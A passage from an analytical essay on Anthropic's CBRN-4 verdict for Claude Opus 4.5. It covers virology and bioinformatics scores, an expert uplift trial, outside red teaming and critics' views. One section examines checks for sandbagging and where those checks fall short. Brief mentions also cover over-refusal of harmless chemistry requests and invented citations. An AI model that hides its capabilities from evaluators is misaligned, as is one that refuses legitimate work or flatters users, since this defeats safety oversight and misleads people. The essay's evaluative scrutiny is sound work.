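| Creative biology | 0.488 | 0.524 |
| Computational biology tasks below the lower bound | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 outscored Sonnet 4.5 on both virology tasks. This is false for task 1, where Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89. In its overview of the biology results, Anthropic also wrote that Opus 4.5 outscored Opus 4.1 on both tasks, but Opus 4.1 had scored 0.85 or 0.86 on task 1, depending on the document. Anthropic corrected several small errors in the card over the following two weeks, but not this one.

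The mistake makes the model look more capable than it was, so it would not hide a danger. Anthropic gave the supposed improvement on both tasks as a reason for choosing ASL-3, but the choice is still justified without it because both scores are above the 80% rule-in threshold.

Anthropic described Opus 4.5's performance on the remaining tests as "comparable" to that of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. That is a fair description of VCT, where the gain of 4.8 percentage points over Opus 4.1 is only slightly larger than one standard error. It does not fit LAB-Bench, where Opus 4.5 did far better than Opus 4.1:

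| LAB-Bench task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Cloning | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Figures | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The cropping tool probably accounts for some of the gain on figures, but the other three tasks are text questions. Anthropic acknowledged elsewhere in the card that Opus 4.5 had beaten the previous high scores. LAB-Bench is a CBRN-3 test, so these results could not have changed the model's safeguards, but they suggest that Opus 4.5 improved more in general biology than "comparable" implies.

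On creative biology, the rise from 0.488 to 0.524 is well within the margin of error. But Opus 4.5 scored 0.11 higher than Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic suggested as an example of an earlier model to compare against. If both scores have a margin of about 0.08, the margin for the difference is √(0.08² + 0.08²), which is also about 0.11. The improvement over nine months of releases was therefore just about detectable on this test.

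### Six tasks and no stated rule

The November card omits the September rule that a mean score below the lower bound supports ruling out ASL-4. Anthropic explained only that outside partners helped set the bounds for each computational biology task.

Anthropic stated plainly that Opus 4.5 had crossed the lower bound on three of the six tasks, the same three as earlier models. But it still wrote in the overview that Opus 4.5 "continued to perform below the rule-out threshold" on the six tasks, which is true of only three of them.

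Without the rule, it is hard to tell what the result contributes to the verdict. By the September standard, three tasks support a rule-out and the other three are no longer useful for one. Anthropic's remark about earlier models suggests a different reading, that the result is reassuring because nothing got worse. That would be a good argument if other evidence had shown that the earlier models were far from CBRN-4, but for Sonnet 4.5 these same tasks had been the main evidence.

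Anthropic also did not repeat its September warnings that leaked answers inflated some of the scores and that the model was "trending towards" being able to speed up this kind of work. It may have fixed the leakage, but it did not report doing so. *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi's review of the card, notes that Opus 4.5 had not crossed any of the upper bounds. This is probably the strongest reassurance that the six tasks provide.

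### A new test in bioinformatics

Anthropic added one automated test to the CBRN-4 set. The model has to process raw DNA or RNA sequencing data to answer a biological question. Anthropic took the workflows from published papers, and experts wrote questions about their intermediate and final results.

Anthropic included this test, which has no specific connection to weapons, because a model that can't speed up scientists' work on basic tasks is unlikely to be much use to a state program. A low score would have been evidence that the model had not reached the CBRN-4 threshold.

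Opus 4.5 scored 73.7% on the full test. On a subset of the tasks that experts with relevant PhDs had also completed, it scored 73.2%, about 11 percentage points above the experts' 62.3%. According to thezvi, Opus 4.1, released about three months earlier, had scored 62.1%, roughly level with the experts.

Anthropic gave this result little weight because it considered it "only an early signal" of growing ability in biology and thought the improvement over the human experts was too modest to count as a significant acceleration of bioinformatics.

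It also wrote that it was "unable to rule out that Claude performs below human experts", which is presumably a slip. Literally, this means that Claude might be worse than the experts, but the problem was that the test could no longer show that Claude was worse. thezvi found the wording strange and thought the scores mostly did rule out that Claude was worse, since Claude did about equally well on the subset and the full test.

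He also asked what score would count as a significant acceleration, such as 80% or 90%. Anthropic had not set a threshold, so it decided what the result meant after seeing it. Accuracy is a poor measure of acceleration, because a model that is only as accurate as a specialist could still speed up a research team considerably if it finishes in minutes what takes the specialist a day. The test compares their accuracy, but Anthropic did not report how long either took.

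Still, processing sequencing data well falls far short of substantially helping a weapons program. The result removes one possible reason for ruling out CBRN-4 but gives little reason to think the model had reached it.

Later Claude models continued to improve at this kind of work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a different set of 99 tasks that Anthropic used in 2026. Up to five experts attempted each task, and 76 of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. Claude Mythos Preview reached 82.6% on those 76. Results on the 23 tasks that no expert solved were less reliable, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of these might have no solution.

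### "Significantly far away"

Anthropic made two statements about CBRN-4 in the Opus 4.5 card, more than 100 pages apart. It wrote that "current models are significantly far away from the CBRN-4 threshold" when describing the threat, and that ruling out the threshold was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like" when explaining the release decision.

The first statement is nearly identical to one in the Sonnet 4.5 card and may have been carried over with the surrounding text. The second was new. Anthropic explained that Opus 4.5 was approaching or passing high scores on the tests meant to rule out the threshold, and that it had been "meaningfully more helpful" than earlier models to the experts in the uplift trial. Anthropic also expected that a clear rule-out might soon be "difficult or impossible under the current regime".

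The largest source of doubt was Anthropic's admittedly limited understanding of who the attackers would be, which capabilities would matter to them, and how a given capability would translate into real-world risk. Anthropic attributed this partly to restricted access to information, which is plausible because governments keep most of what they know about state weapons programs secret.

Both statements could be sincere. Anthropic's best guess might have been that the model was far from the threshold, and it might have known that the guess was rough. But a company that doesn't know which capabilities would take a model across a threshold would have trouble estimating how far away the model is. In practice, "significantly far away" could only mean that the model still made errors that seemed serious to the people testing it.

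This matters because the policy required Opus 4.5 to be sufficiently far from CBRN-4, whereas Anthropic formally concluded only that the model "does not cross" that threshold. The sentence about current models being "significantly far away" comes closest to meeting the requirement, but it is the less carefully argued of the two.

The policy also requires Anthropic to make a compelling case that it has mapped the most important threats. That case is hard to make with a limited understanding of the actors and capabilities involved. Anthropic may have made a fuller case in its internal report on the tests. Judging by the published evidence, the verdict on CBRN-4 is plausible, but it is much more doubtful that Anthropic met the policy's standard for reaching it.

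In May, Anthropic had doubts about CBRN-3 and gave Opus 4 the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It did not do the same with CBRN-4 in November. The obvious difference is that the ASL-3 safeguards were ready in May, while no ASL-4 safeguards existed yet.

Anthropic's other ASL-4 threshold, on automated AI research, had also become hard to rule out. Anthropic therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report would meet the main extra requirement of that threshold, so the company would no longer have to decide exactly when a model had crossed the threshold. For CBRN-4, Anthropic promised only to prioritize work on threat models, tests and safeguards.

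Few customers are likely to have noticed any of this. The safety section of Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, did not mention CBRN-4 and referred readers to the system card for details of the safety tests. It called the model the company's "most robustly aligned" and described its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

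### Could the model have been holding back?

The low scores in this argument are reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Anthropic therefore checked whether Opus 4.5 might be deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging") on tests of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to avoid the stricter safeguards that a high score could bring.

Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of a partly trained snapshot, the final training run and the two newest helpful-only versions. Claude Sonnet 4 graded each one for refusals, deliberate errors, unhelpfulness and any sign that the tested model was considering these. A researcher then reviewed the transcripts it flagged.

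The one real problem the check found was that even the two newest helpful-only versions often refused to answer on the DNA screening test. Earlier helpful-only versions had refused less than 10% of the time on every task in that test. Anthropic did not think the refusals affected its assessment much, because the earlier versions did about as well as the newest ones on its other biology tests and because the CBRN-4 verdict did not depend on the DNA screening test. In every other case, the researcher concluded that Sonnet 4 had flagged the transcript by mistake.

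Anthropic also looked for abilities that seemed to disappear during training. It ran each test 30 times on successive snapshots and searched for cases where an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile result was better than a later one's 70th-percentile result. It found such drops only on two AI research tests that rewarded cheating and on tests where the later snapshot refused more often, for which it had helpful-only results to use instead. This method would catch a model that began to hide an ability partway through training, but not one that had never shown it.

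In a third check, Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on prompts that didn't, to find a pattern associated with awareness of being tested. It found a pattern for refusal by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. It then suppressed these patterns while the model answered LAB-Bench questions about protocols and cloning. If Opus 4.5 had been holding back because it suspected a test, its scores should have risen, but they did not change significantly.

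That result is useful but narrow. LAB-Bench is a public set of harmless questions, and Opus 4.5 already answered about 91% of the protocol questions correctly, so there was little hidden ability left to find. A model with a reason to hide its ability would be more likely to do so on the CBRN-4 tests, and Anthropic did not report suppressing these patterns there.

Anthropic acknowledged that it would probably miss sandbagging if it was subtle enough and the model never put it into words. But it thought current models were unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes mentioning it in their reasoning. thezvi accepted this for Opus 4.5 but warned that the logic "won't work forever". He suggested that testers could also look for abilities that don't fit together, which is how people get caught pretending to be less able than they are. A model that hides a skill on one test also has to hide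 it everywhere else the skill would show.

Anthropic used nearly the same method on its next Opus model, again with 1,000 transcripts. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's card, thezvi wrote that relying on models to reveal their intentions would probably fail "exactly when we get into big trouble".

### Critics who agreed with the verdict

The best-known critics of Anthropic's decision objected that little of the confidence in it could come from the published evidence, though they did not think the decision was wrong.

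Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below CBRN-4 and the other thresholds Anthropic considered. But he would have been much less sure from the system card alone, whose evidence he found weak. His confidence depended largely on assuming that Opus 4.5 was a fairly continuous step from earlier models and not a big increase in scale. He also relied on outside measurements of what AI models can do, and on assumptions about Anthropic's tests that he found hard to spell out.

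On biology, Greenblatt thought the rule-out depended mostly on the uplift trial. The result was extremely close to Anthropic's warning line, and he was unsure how much to trust a trial that only produced written protocols. He thought the company's biology tests were so hard for outsiders to interpret that third parties should review them and give their own judgment.

The automated scores give mixed support to his assumption of continuity. Opus 4.5 made small gains on creative biology and crossed no new bounds on the computational tasks, but its gains on LAB-Bench and bioinformatics were much larger. Inferring continuity from the slow change in CBRN-4 scores assumes that those tests measured the right things.

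Greenblatt blamed the weak assurance partly on Anthropic, which he thought was supposed to do better, and partly on the difficulty of the problem. He believed Anthropic was still probably doing a better job than other AI companies. He would have found it fairly reasonable for Anthropic to say openly that good testing was too hard, that it had more important things to do, and that it was making its best guess. He objected that the company presented its tests as providing more assurance than they did.

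Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher whom thezvi quoted in his review, also thought the model was safe enough. But he saw "a concerning shift from benchmarks to vibes", because benchmarks could no longer rule out the risk with confidence and the final decision relied heavily on experts.

thezvi accepted that Opus 4.5 was below ASL-4 and developed the same worry into a criticism of the process. When a model passes a rule-out test, he argued, the company needs a new rule-out that amounts to more than its impression after looking at the results. If a test is labeled a rule-in test and the model passes it, the matching safeguards should follow except in extraordinary circumstances. Instead, he saw a habit forming in which senior people decide and nobody can veto them, and he wanted more points at which someone could.

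His point about rule-in tests made no difference to Opus 4.5's safeguards. The model was above the rule-in line for CBRN-3, and it got ASL-3 safeguards. For CBRN-4, the closest equivalents were the upper bounds on the computational tasks, and the model had crossed none of them. His point about lost rule-outs is more serious, because the bioinformatics test and half of the computational tasks no longer provided a rule-out.

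"Vibes" is not quite a fair description of the biology evidence as a whole. The uplift trial relied on people, but Anthropic set its warning thresholds before seeing the results, and watching experts attempt a task addresses the real question more directly than a multiple-choice score does. The word better fits the bioinformatics result and the decision about how to weigh all the evidence. It fits best in AI research, where Opus 4.5 had reached most of the limits set for automated tests and Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 employees. thezvi thought such a survey could settle the matter, but that Anthropic should declare in advance that it would be the deciding measure.

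Anthropic had anticipated some of this, writing in the card that models would soon solve nearly all short, well-defined tasks and that its assessments might therefore "need to depend more on expert judgments". That explains why the benchmarks were becoming less useful, but Anthropic did not say there who should check the judgments that replace them.

Anthropic later moved towards the outside review that Greenblatt had asked for. Under the 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it aims to have credible, independent parties review its Risk Reports. In one early example, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion.

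thezvi had set a deadline of his own. By the time of Opus 5, he wrote, Anthropic should in practice be fully at ASL-4. When Opus 4.6 came out, he again thought ASL-3 was the right decision, but in *Claude Opus 4.6* he described the process behind it as "breaking down" and doubted that it would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. In July 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5 with ASL-3 protections, having judged that the model could help make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones.

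## The virology uplift trial

Anthropic's judgment that Opus 4.5 fell short of CBRN-4 depended heavily on a trial in which PhD-level experts were asked to write a complete, step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. One group used Opus 4.5, and a control group had only the internet. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric for marking the protocols.

Unlike the May trial of acquisition plans, which concerned CBRN-3, this one concerned CBRN-4, so it needed people who already had advanced training.

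### Design and warning lines

Each protocol got a score, expressed as a fraction of the available points, and a count of critical failures, out of a possible 18. Anthropic gave more detail in its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, where it described a 96-point rubric and wrote that any one of the 18 critical failures would make the whole procedure fail.

The participants used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5. It came from an earlier snapshot because a trial like this takes much longer than an automated test. Anthropic compared scores on the automated tests and concluded that the snapshot performed as well as the released model.

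Before the trial, Anthropic set two warning lines:

- The group with the model scores, on average, more than twice as high as the control group.
- The group with the model averages fewer than 4.5 critical failures, or 25% of the possible 18.

Crossing either line would be "an important signal of increasing model capabilities". Anthropic did not say that this would mean the model had reached CBRN-4, or how the company would respond.

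### How close the result came

Anthropic published results for Opus 4.5 and two earlier models. The last row gives control scores, derived by dividing each model group's score by its uplift.

| | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score with the model | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 | None |
| Uplift over the control group | 1.32× | 1.82× | 1.97× | Above 2× |
| Mean critical failures | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 | Below 4.5 |
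| Control group's score (derived) | 0.305 | 0.274 | 0.339 | None |

Opus 4.5 stayed on the safe side of both lines, but only just in the case of uplift. The score that would have reached 2× also follows from the published figures:

0.668 / 1.97 ≈ 0.339

2 × 0.339 ≈ 0.678

The group with Opus 4.5 would have reached the threshold if its average score had been 0.01 higher, or about one point per protocol on the 96-point rubric.

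Even if everyone with the model had written a perfect protocol, uplift could not have exceeded 1 / 0.339, or about 2.95. The result of 1.97 is therefore larger than it sounds, at about two-thirds of the maximum.

### Why a longer trial can lower the ratio

The Opus 4 groups had two days to complete the task, while the Opus 4.5 groups had four. Anthropic said the extra time raised the control group's score, so it compared each model with the control group from the same trial.

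That is the right comparison, but it doesn't make the ratios equivalent. Suppose two more days had added 0.066 to the scores of both groups in the Opus 4 trial, enough to bring its control group up to the level of the later one. The uplift would have fallen from 1.82 to:

(0.498 + 0.066) / (0.274 + 0.066) ≈ 1.66

The model would have added the same number of points as before, but the ratio would be lower because the control group scored higher. A fixed 2× threshold is therefore harder to reach in a longer trial. Reaching it would have required a score of about 0.55 with the Opus 4 control group, compared with 0.68 with the Opus 4.5 control group.

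The uplift ratio rose by only 8% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but other measures show a larger improvement. Opus 4 raised scores by about 0.22 over its control group, and Opus 4.5 raised them by about 0.33, nearly 50% more. The gain with Opus 4 equaled 31% of the points its control group had missed, compared with 50% for Opus 4.5.

The extra days may not explain the higher control score. Anthropic later reported that participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had 16 hours, spread over four days. It has not published the hours for the Opus 4 trial. If that trial's two days were full working days, both groups had about the same working time, and the difference may come from who happened to be in each control group.

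### What a near miss rules out

In November, Anthropic did not give the group sizes or a margin of error for the ratio. It later reported in the Mythos Preview card that ten people had used Opus 4.5 and 11 had been in the control group. If one of the ten Opus 4.5 users had scored 0.10 higher, their average would have reached the 2× line.

The groups for the earlier models were probably small too. If failures are whole numbers, an average of 8.36 for Opus 4 requires at least 11 people, and an average of 9.57 for Sonnet 3.7 requires at least seven.

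The uncertainty in the ratio depends on how much participants' scores varied. Assume, for illustration, a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. The standard errors of the two averages are then 0.10/√10, or 0.032, and 0.10/√11, or 0.030. The standard error of the ratio is roughly:

1.97 × √((0.032 / 0.668)² + (0.030 / 0.339)²) ≈ 0.20

A 95% range would run from about 1.6 to 2.4, so the true uplift could easily be above 2. Anthropic would have needed nearly 2,000 people in each group to distinguish 1.97 from 2 with any confidence. No realistic trial could be that large, so a result this close to 2 should count as neither above nor below it.

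The evidence for Anthropic is somewhat stronger on the other line, which Opus 4.5 missed by 1.3 failures. If each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent of the others, the standard error of the average would be about 0.6, and the gap would be about two standard errors. Real participants differ in skill, which would make the error larger, but this result is still clearer than the one for uplift.

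Anthropic argued that both lines were "highly conservative" because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and because writing a protocol may have little to do with carrying it out.

The first reason is strong if the protocol has to work as written. Under the same simple assumption about failures, a group averaging 5.8 would produce a flawless protocol about once in 1,000 attempts, and a group at the warning line of 4.5 would do so about six times in 1,000. A model could therefore cross the line and still leave nearly all its users with a protocol that doesn't work.

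However, the trial measured what people could write in 16 hours, without feedback from experiments. A weapons program could test each stage, find out what went wrong and ask the model for help again. A simple count of failures also doesn't reflect how long each one would take to find, which might be days or months.

The second reason applies to low scores as well as high ones. If written protocols are a poor guide to laboratory work, neither is strong evidence about the risk.

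The trial is therefore decent evidence that biologists with Opus 4.5 could not quickly write a working protocol for this virus, but much weaker evidence of how far the model was from CBRN-4. Greenblatt's complaint that the result came extremely close to the warning line is fair, at least for uplift.

### Can volunteers stand in for a state program?

The participants were well chosen in one respect, because they were close to the starting point in the working definition of CBRN-4, which runs from entry-level PhD biologists to a world-class state team. Anthropic described them as PhD-level biologists without expertise in bioweapons or defense.

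The trial's comparison with the internet shows only how much the model adds. The trial did not test world-class specialists, and Anthropic reported no scores for them on the same rubric, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 0.668 is close to a specialist's level or far below it.

A weapons program would also have a team, laboratories and years to work. Its members might care more about success than people hired for a few days do. Anthropic has published little about how it recruited for this trial. For the May trial, it contracted participants from the companies SepalAI and Mercor, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

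The task covers only part of the threshold. CBRN-4 includes help with designing novel weapons, but the trial used a virus with a published protocol. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic listed the same kind of trial under known biological weapons, not novel ones. That classification makes sense, but it makes the trial weaker evidence about a state program, which might try to develop a novel weapon.

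Later evidence suggests that trials using participants without weapons or defense expertise can understate what more specialized users could do. Anthropic had ten PhD-level biologists without such expertise use Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic biological attack. External graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. Specialists who red-teamed the same model could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplied abilities people already had.

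On the other hand, specialists may need less help. Anyone who scores above 0.5 without the model cannot double that score with it, so a 2× threshold would miss a model that took a strong team from 0.6 to a nearly perfect score. That model could be more dangerous than one that takes a weak team from 0.3 to 0.6.

### The trial's later runs

Anthropic repeated the trial in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. After consulting experts, it lowered the failure line from 4.5 to 1.8, or from 25% to 10% of the possible 18. It said the new line better represented the bottlenecks people would meet in trying to carry out a complex protocol. It did not mention the 2× line.

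A good argument for the change is that with an average of 1.8 independent failures, about 15% of protocols would be flawless, compared with less than 1% at the old threshold. Anthropic had also warned in November that it might update the thresholds. But it made the threshold for raising an alarm much harder to reach just after a model had come close to the old one.

The change soon made a difference:

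| Group | Size | Days allowed | Mean critical failures | Below 4.5? | Below 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 | No | No |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | No | No |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview without a participant | 5 runs | Not applicable | 4.0 | Yes | No |

Mythos Preview would have triggered the warning under the thresholds that applied to Opus 4.5, but it did not come close to the new threshold. Anthropic reported that no participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6.

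The runs without a participant may be the more important result. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview extra tools and let it write the protocol by itself. All five attempts scored at or above the median for biologists using the model, though each still had three to five critical failures. This may mean that the biologists added little and the trial mostly measured how well the model writes protocols, or that the participants didn't know how to use the model well.

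The Opus 4.6 result shows how noisy these comparisons are. Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, yet people using it scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.61 for those who had used Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less, but the same 16 hours of working time. Differences in the participants or chance may explain much of the gap. If so, chance might also explain part of the apparent improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5.

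The score of 0.61 also differs from the 0.668 that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 in November, and the number of critical failures changed from 5.8 to 5.6. Anthropic did not explain either revision. If the control group's score stayed at 0.339, the revised uplift is 0.61 / 0.339, or about 1.80×, slightly below the figure for Opus 4. If remarking also lowered the control score to 0.305 or less, uplift would be at least 2×. The original card's uplift figure, just under 2×, is therefore not reliable to two decimal places.

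### Similar trials of later models

Anthropic also ran a trial closer to the part of CBRN-4 that concerns novel weapons. It split 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with a model and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the result would be worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded.

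The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the experts who marked the reports did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic also found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Doubling the score did not count as a warning here, although anything above 2× would have in the virology trial.

The virology trial does not appear in the list of tests for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model from June 2026. Anthropic instead ran trials with teams, which better resemble a weapons program. In one trial, each of five teams had a PhD biologist, an operations expert and someone skilled at using language models. Every team's plan for a catastrophic biological attack had critical gaps.

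Anthropic ran a second exercise on a harmless problem in plant biology, pairing three generalist biologists and three specialists in plant disease with language model experts for 16 hours. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this its strongest piece of evidence that the model might help with novel weapons.

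The exercise compared generalists with specialists, which is much closer to the question behind CBRN-4 than a comparison with the internet. But it was very small, and the result did not fully replicate when Anthropic repeated it with five teams and a newer model, Mythos 5.1. In the repeat, the specialists scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

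Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, because it judged that the model did not exceed Mythos 5's capabilities.

### From a written protocol to the laboratory

Anthropic's trial ended when participants submitted their protocols. The best evidence on lab work comes from a trial of novices that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. About as many people completed the core tasks with AI models as with the internet alone.

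Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory without instruction. They had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The models had no safety classifiers to block answers.

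The models did help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In the four tasks that followed basic training in measuring liquids, the AI group completed 21 of 22 intermediate steps at a higher rate than the control group.

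They had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a physical technique that is hard to describe in text.

Experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much larger effect. In a companion survey, they predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the control group would finish the core tasks, but fewer than 7% of either group did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

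Novices had gained much more from AI on the written tests that Zhang and colleagues ran, except in long-form virology. There the control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspected that AI had not helped there because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants only had to interpret it.

That exception matters for Anthropic's trial, which also used a published procedure. Some of the uplift from Opus 4.5 may have come from the model finding and combining the right papers quickly. This would be useful to a small team in a hurry, but probably less useful to a state program with its own specialists and plenty of time.

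The laboratory result supports Anthropic's claim that a written protocol is a poor guide to real-world success. But it can't show that Opus 4.5 was below CBRN-4, because the participants were novices. Hong and colleagues suggested that novices may fail to notice wrong answers or may not know what to ask next, while experts can check a model's suggestions and use the good ones. A trained biologist might therefore benefit more from the model's help in the lab.

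Limited skill with AI may also have held the participants back. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could interpret photographs of their experiments. However, people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

In a February 2026 post for METR, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial argued that studies of expert teams working on novel weapons are essential but much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and the work needs closer supervision. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks to test a finished model before release.

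The post proposed running large trials about twice a year, separately from product launches, and using them to check the quicker tests. If a trial found a problem, a company could tighten a model's safeguards after release. This only works if the stronger safeguards are ready, and METR urged companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. Anthropic had not done this for ASL-4.

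## Outside testers, and the chemical, radiological and nuclear risks

Opus 4.5 was the only one of the four models that outside specialists red-teamed for biological risk before release. The testers were an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity, whom Anthropic did not name, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Both tested how much the model could help someone who already knew the field, the kind of user CBRN-4 concerns.

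### What the testers looked for

The expert spent two days discussing bioweapon ideas and designs with the model, looking for bottlenecks and points of failure. Anthropic set no threshold for this test and instead asked the expert for a detailed report on whether releasing the model would meaningfully help specialists develop novel biological threats.

Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.5 produced some creative ideas for enhanced biological threats that the expert found credible. The expert also noticed that it made fewer critical errors than earlier models when an expert questioned it. Anthropic called these results "a preliminary early warning sign" and planned further testing.

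Two days of one person's work would normally be weak evidence, but it matters more here because neither the virology trial nor the creative biology questions directly tested help with novel weapons. Still, "credible" is vague and could describe either an idea that a specialist would think of in an afternoon or one that would surprise them.

CAISI had the model for one week and red teamed it for at least two or three days. It tested whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and propose novel, creative ideas for biological threats. Anthropic described this work in two sentences and gave no findings. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 4.5 before release, but Anthropic did not say whether that testing covered biology.

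thezvi praised the card for being far more informative than Google's for Gemini 3 Pro, but complained that Anthropic still described several tests without giving the results. "I get it, but damn it," he wrote. Detailed findings could show readers which dangerous ideas are worth pursuing. A general verdict, such as whether CAISI thought the model would substantially help an expert, would give away much less.

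### From "some increase in risk" to no added protection

Anthropic summed up the outside red teaming in one sentence, reporting "some increase in risk, but not enough to require additional protections". It did not estimate the size of the increase or say how large an increase would have required more protections. It attributed the results to "various third parties", which suggests that CAISI also saw some increase, but readers can't confirm this.

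Anthropic may have reasoned that Opus 4.5 helped people come up with credible ideas for weapons but didn't remove the obstacles to turning those ideas into working weapons. PhD-level biologists using the model wrote protocols with several critical failures, even for a known virus.

That argument is reasonable for a small group, but weaker for a state program, which may already have the staff and laboratories for the later stages. A model that supplies credible ideas could help such a program a lot if the program is short of them, but adds little if it already has plenty. The expert's report might help settle this, but Anthropic has not published it.

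Anthropic also left the expert's findings out of the part of the card that explains the CBRN release decision. It discussed the uplift trial and its own limited understanding of state programs there. The credible ideas for enhanced threats appear more than 100 pages later.

Anthropic promised CAISI and the UK institute a minimally redacted copy of its internal capabilities report, so they were better placed than the public to check its conclusion. Anthropic did not say whether either agreed.

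### A larger panel for the next model

Anthropic ran a broader exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. More than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, tested the model on every stage from the first idea to dissemination. According to Anthropic, they generally found it useful for summarizing research and brainstorming quickly, but not consistently able to produce new biological insights. It also invented citations, agreed too readily with users and was poor at separating valuable ideas from implausible ones.

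These findings make the November warning somewhat less alarming. If a larger panel did not find consistent creativity in a newer model, the credible ideas from Opus 4.5 may have been occasional successes among many poor suggestions. An expert could still benefit from the credible ideas, because an expert can discard the poor ones.

CAISI also tested Opus 4.6 for a week, this time with other US government partners, and Anthropic again published no findings. Government testers may get more time in future. Winnipeg Free Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that President Trump had signed an executive order to let the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Companies can choose whether to take part.

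### Chemical weapons

CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, but every capability score Anthropic published for these decisions was about biology. In the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it ran no specific internal tests of chemical risk because it prioritized biological risk. It relied on partners for chemical assessments, but did not name those partners or publish their results.

Anthropic wrote in September that it had "some mitigations" for chemical risks, and in November that it monitored for them. Monitoring may catch someone misusing a model, but it provides no evidence about how much the model could help them.

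The few published findings on chemistry concern how readily the models answer, not their knowledge of the subject. Anthropic listed chemistry among the areas where Sonnet 4.5 still needed to handle academically framed dual-use questions better. Opus 4.5 had the opposite problem, refusing 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. That was a higher rate than thezvi reported for Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1, and chemical weapons were one of the main subjects of these refusals.

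The lack of chemical tests mattered most for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic ruled out CBRN-3 for that model using biology scores alone. A model could do badly at virology and still be useful to someone making a chemical weapon. For the other three models, a worrying chemical result might have led Anthropic to extend the ASL-3 classifiers beyond biology.

Anthropic changed nothing in the Opus 4.6 card, but by April 2026 it had added a chemical test. For Claude Mythos Preview, two experts with extensive defensive experience in chemical weapons synthesis red-teamed the model on known and novel weapons. Anthropic reported that their findings matched those of its biology red teamers, who thought the model was strong at combining published research and weaker at work that needed a new approach. Anthropic also described classifiers that block high-priority chemical weapons content with no legitimate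 use.

This was a modest improvement. Anthropic described the exercise in two sentences and gave no score, threshold or duration. Its automated tests also still covered biology more than other fields. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later verdict, identifies an RNA sequence design task from May 2026 as the newest automated test for novel chemical and biological weapons.

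### Nuclear and radiological weapons

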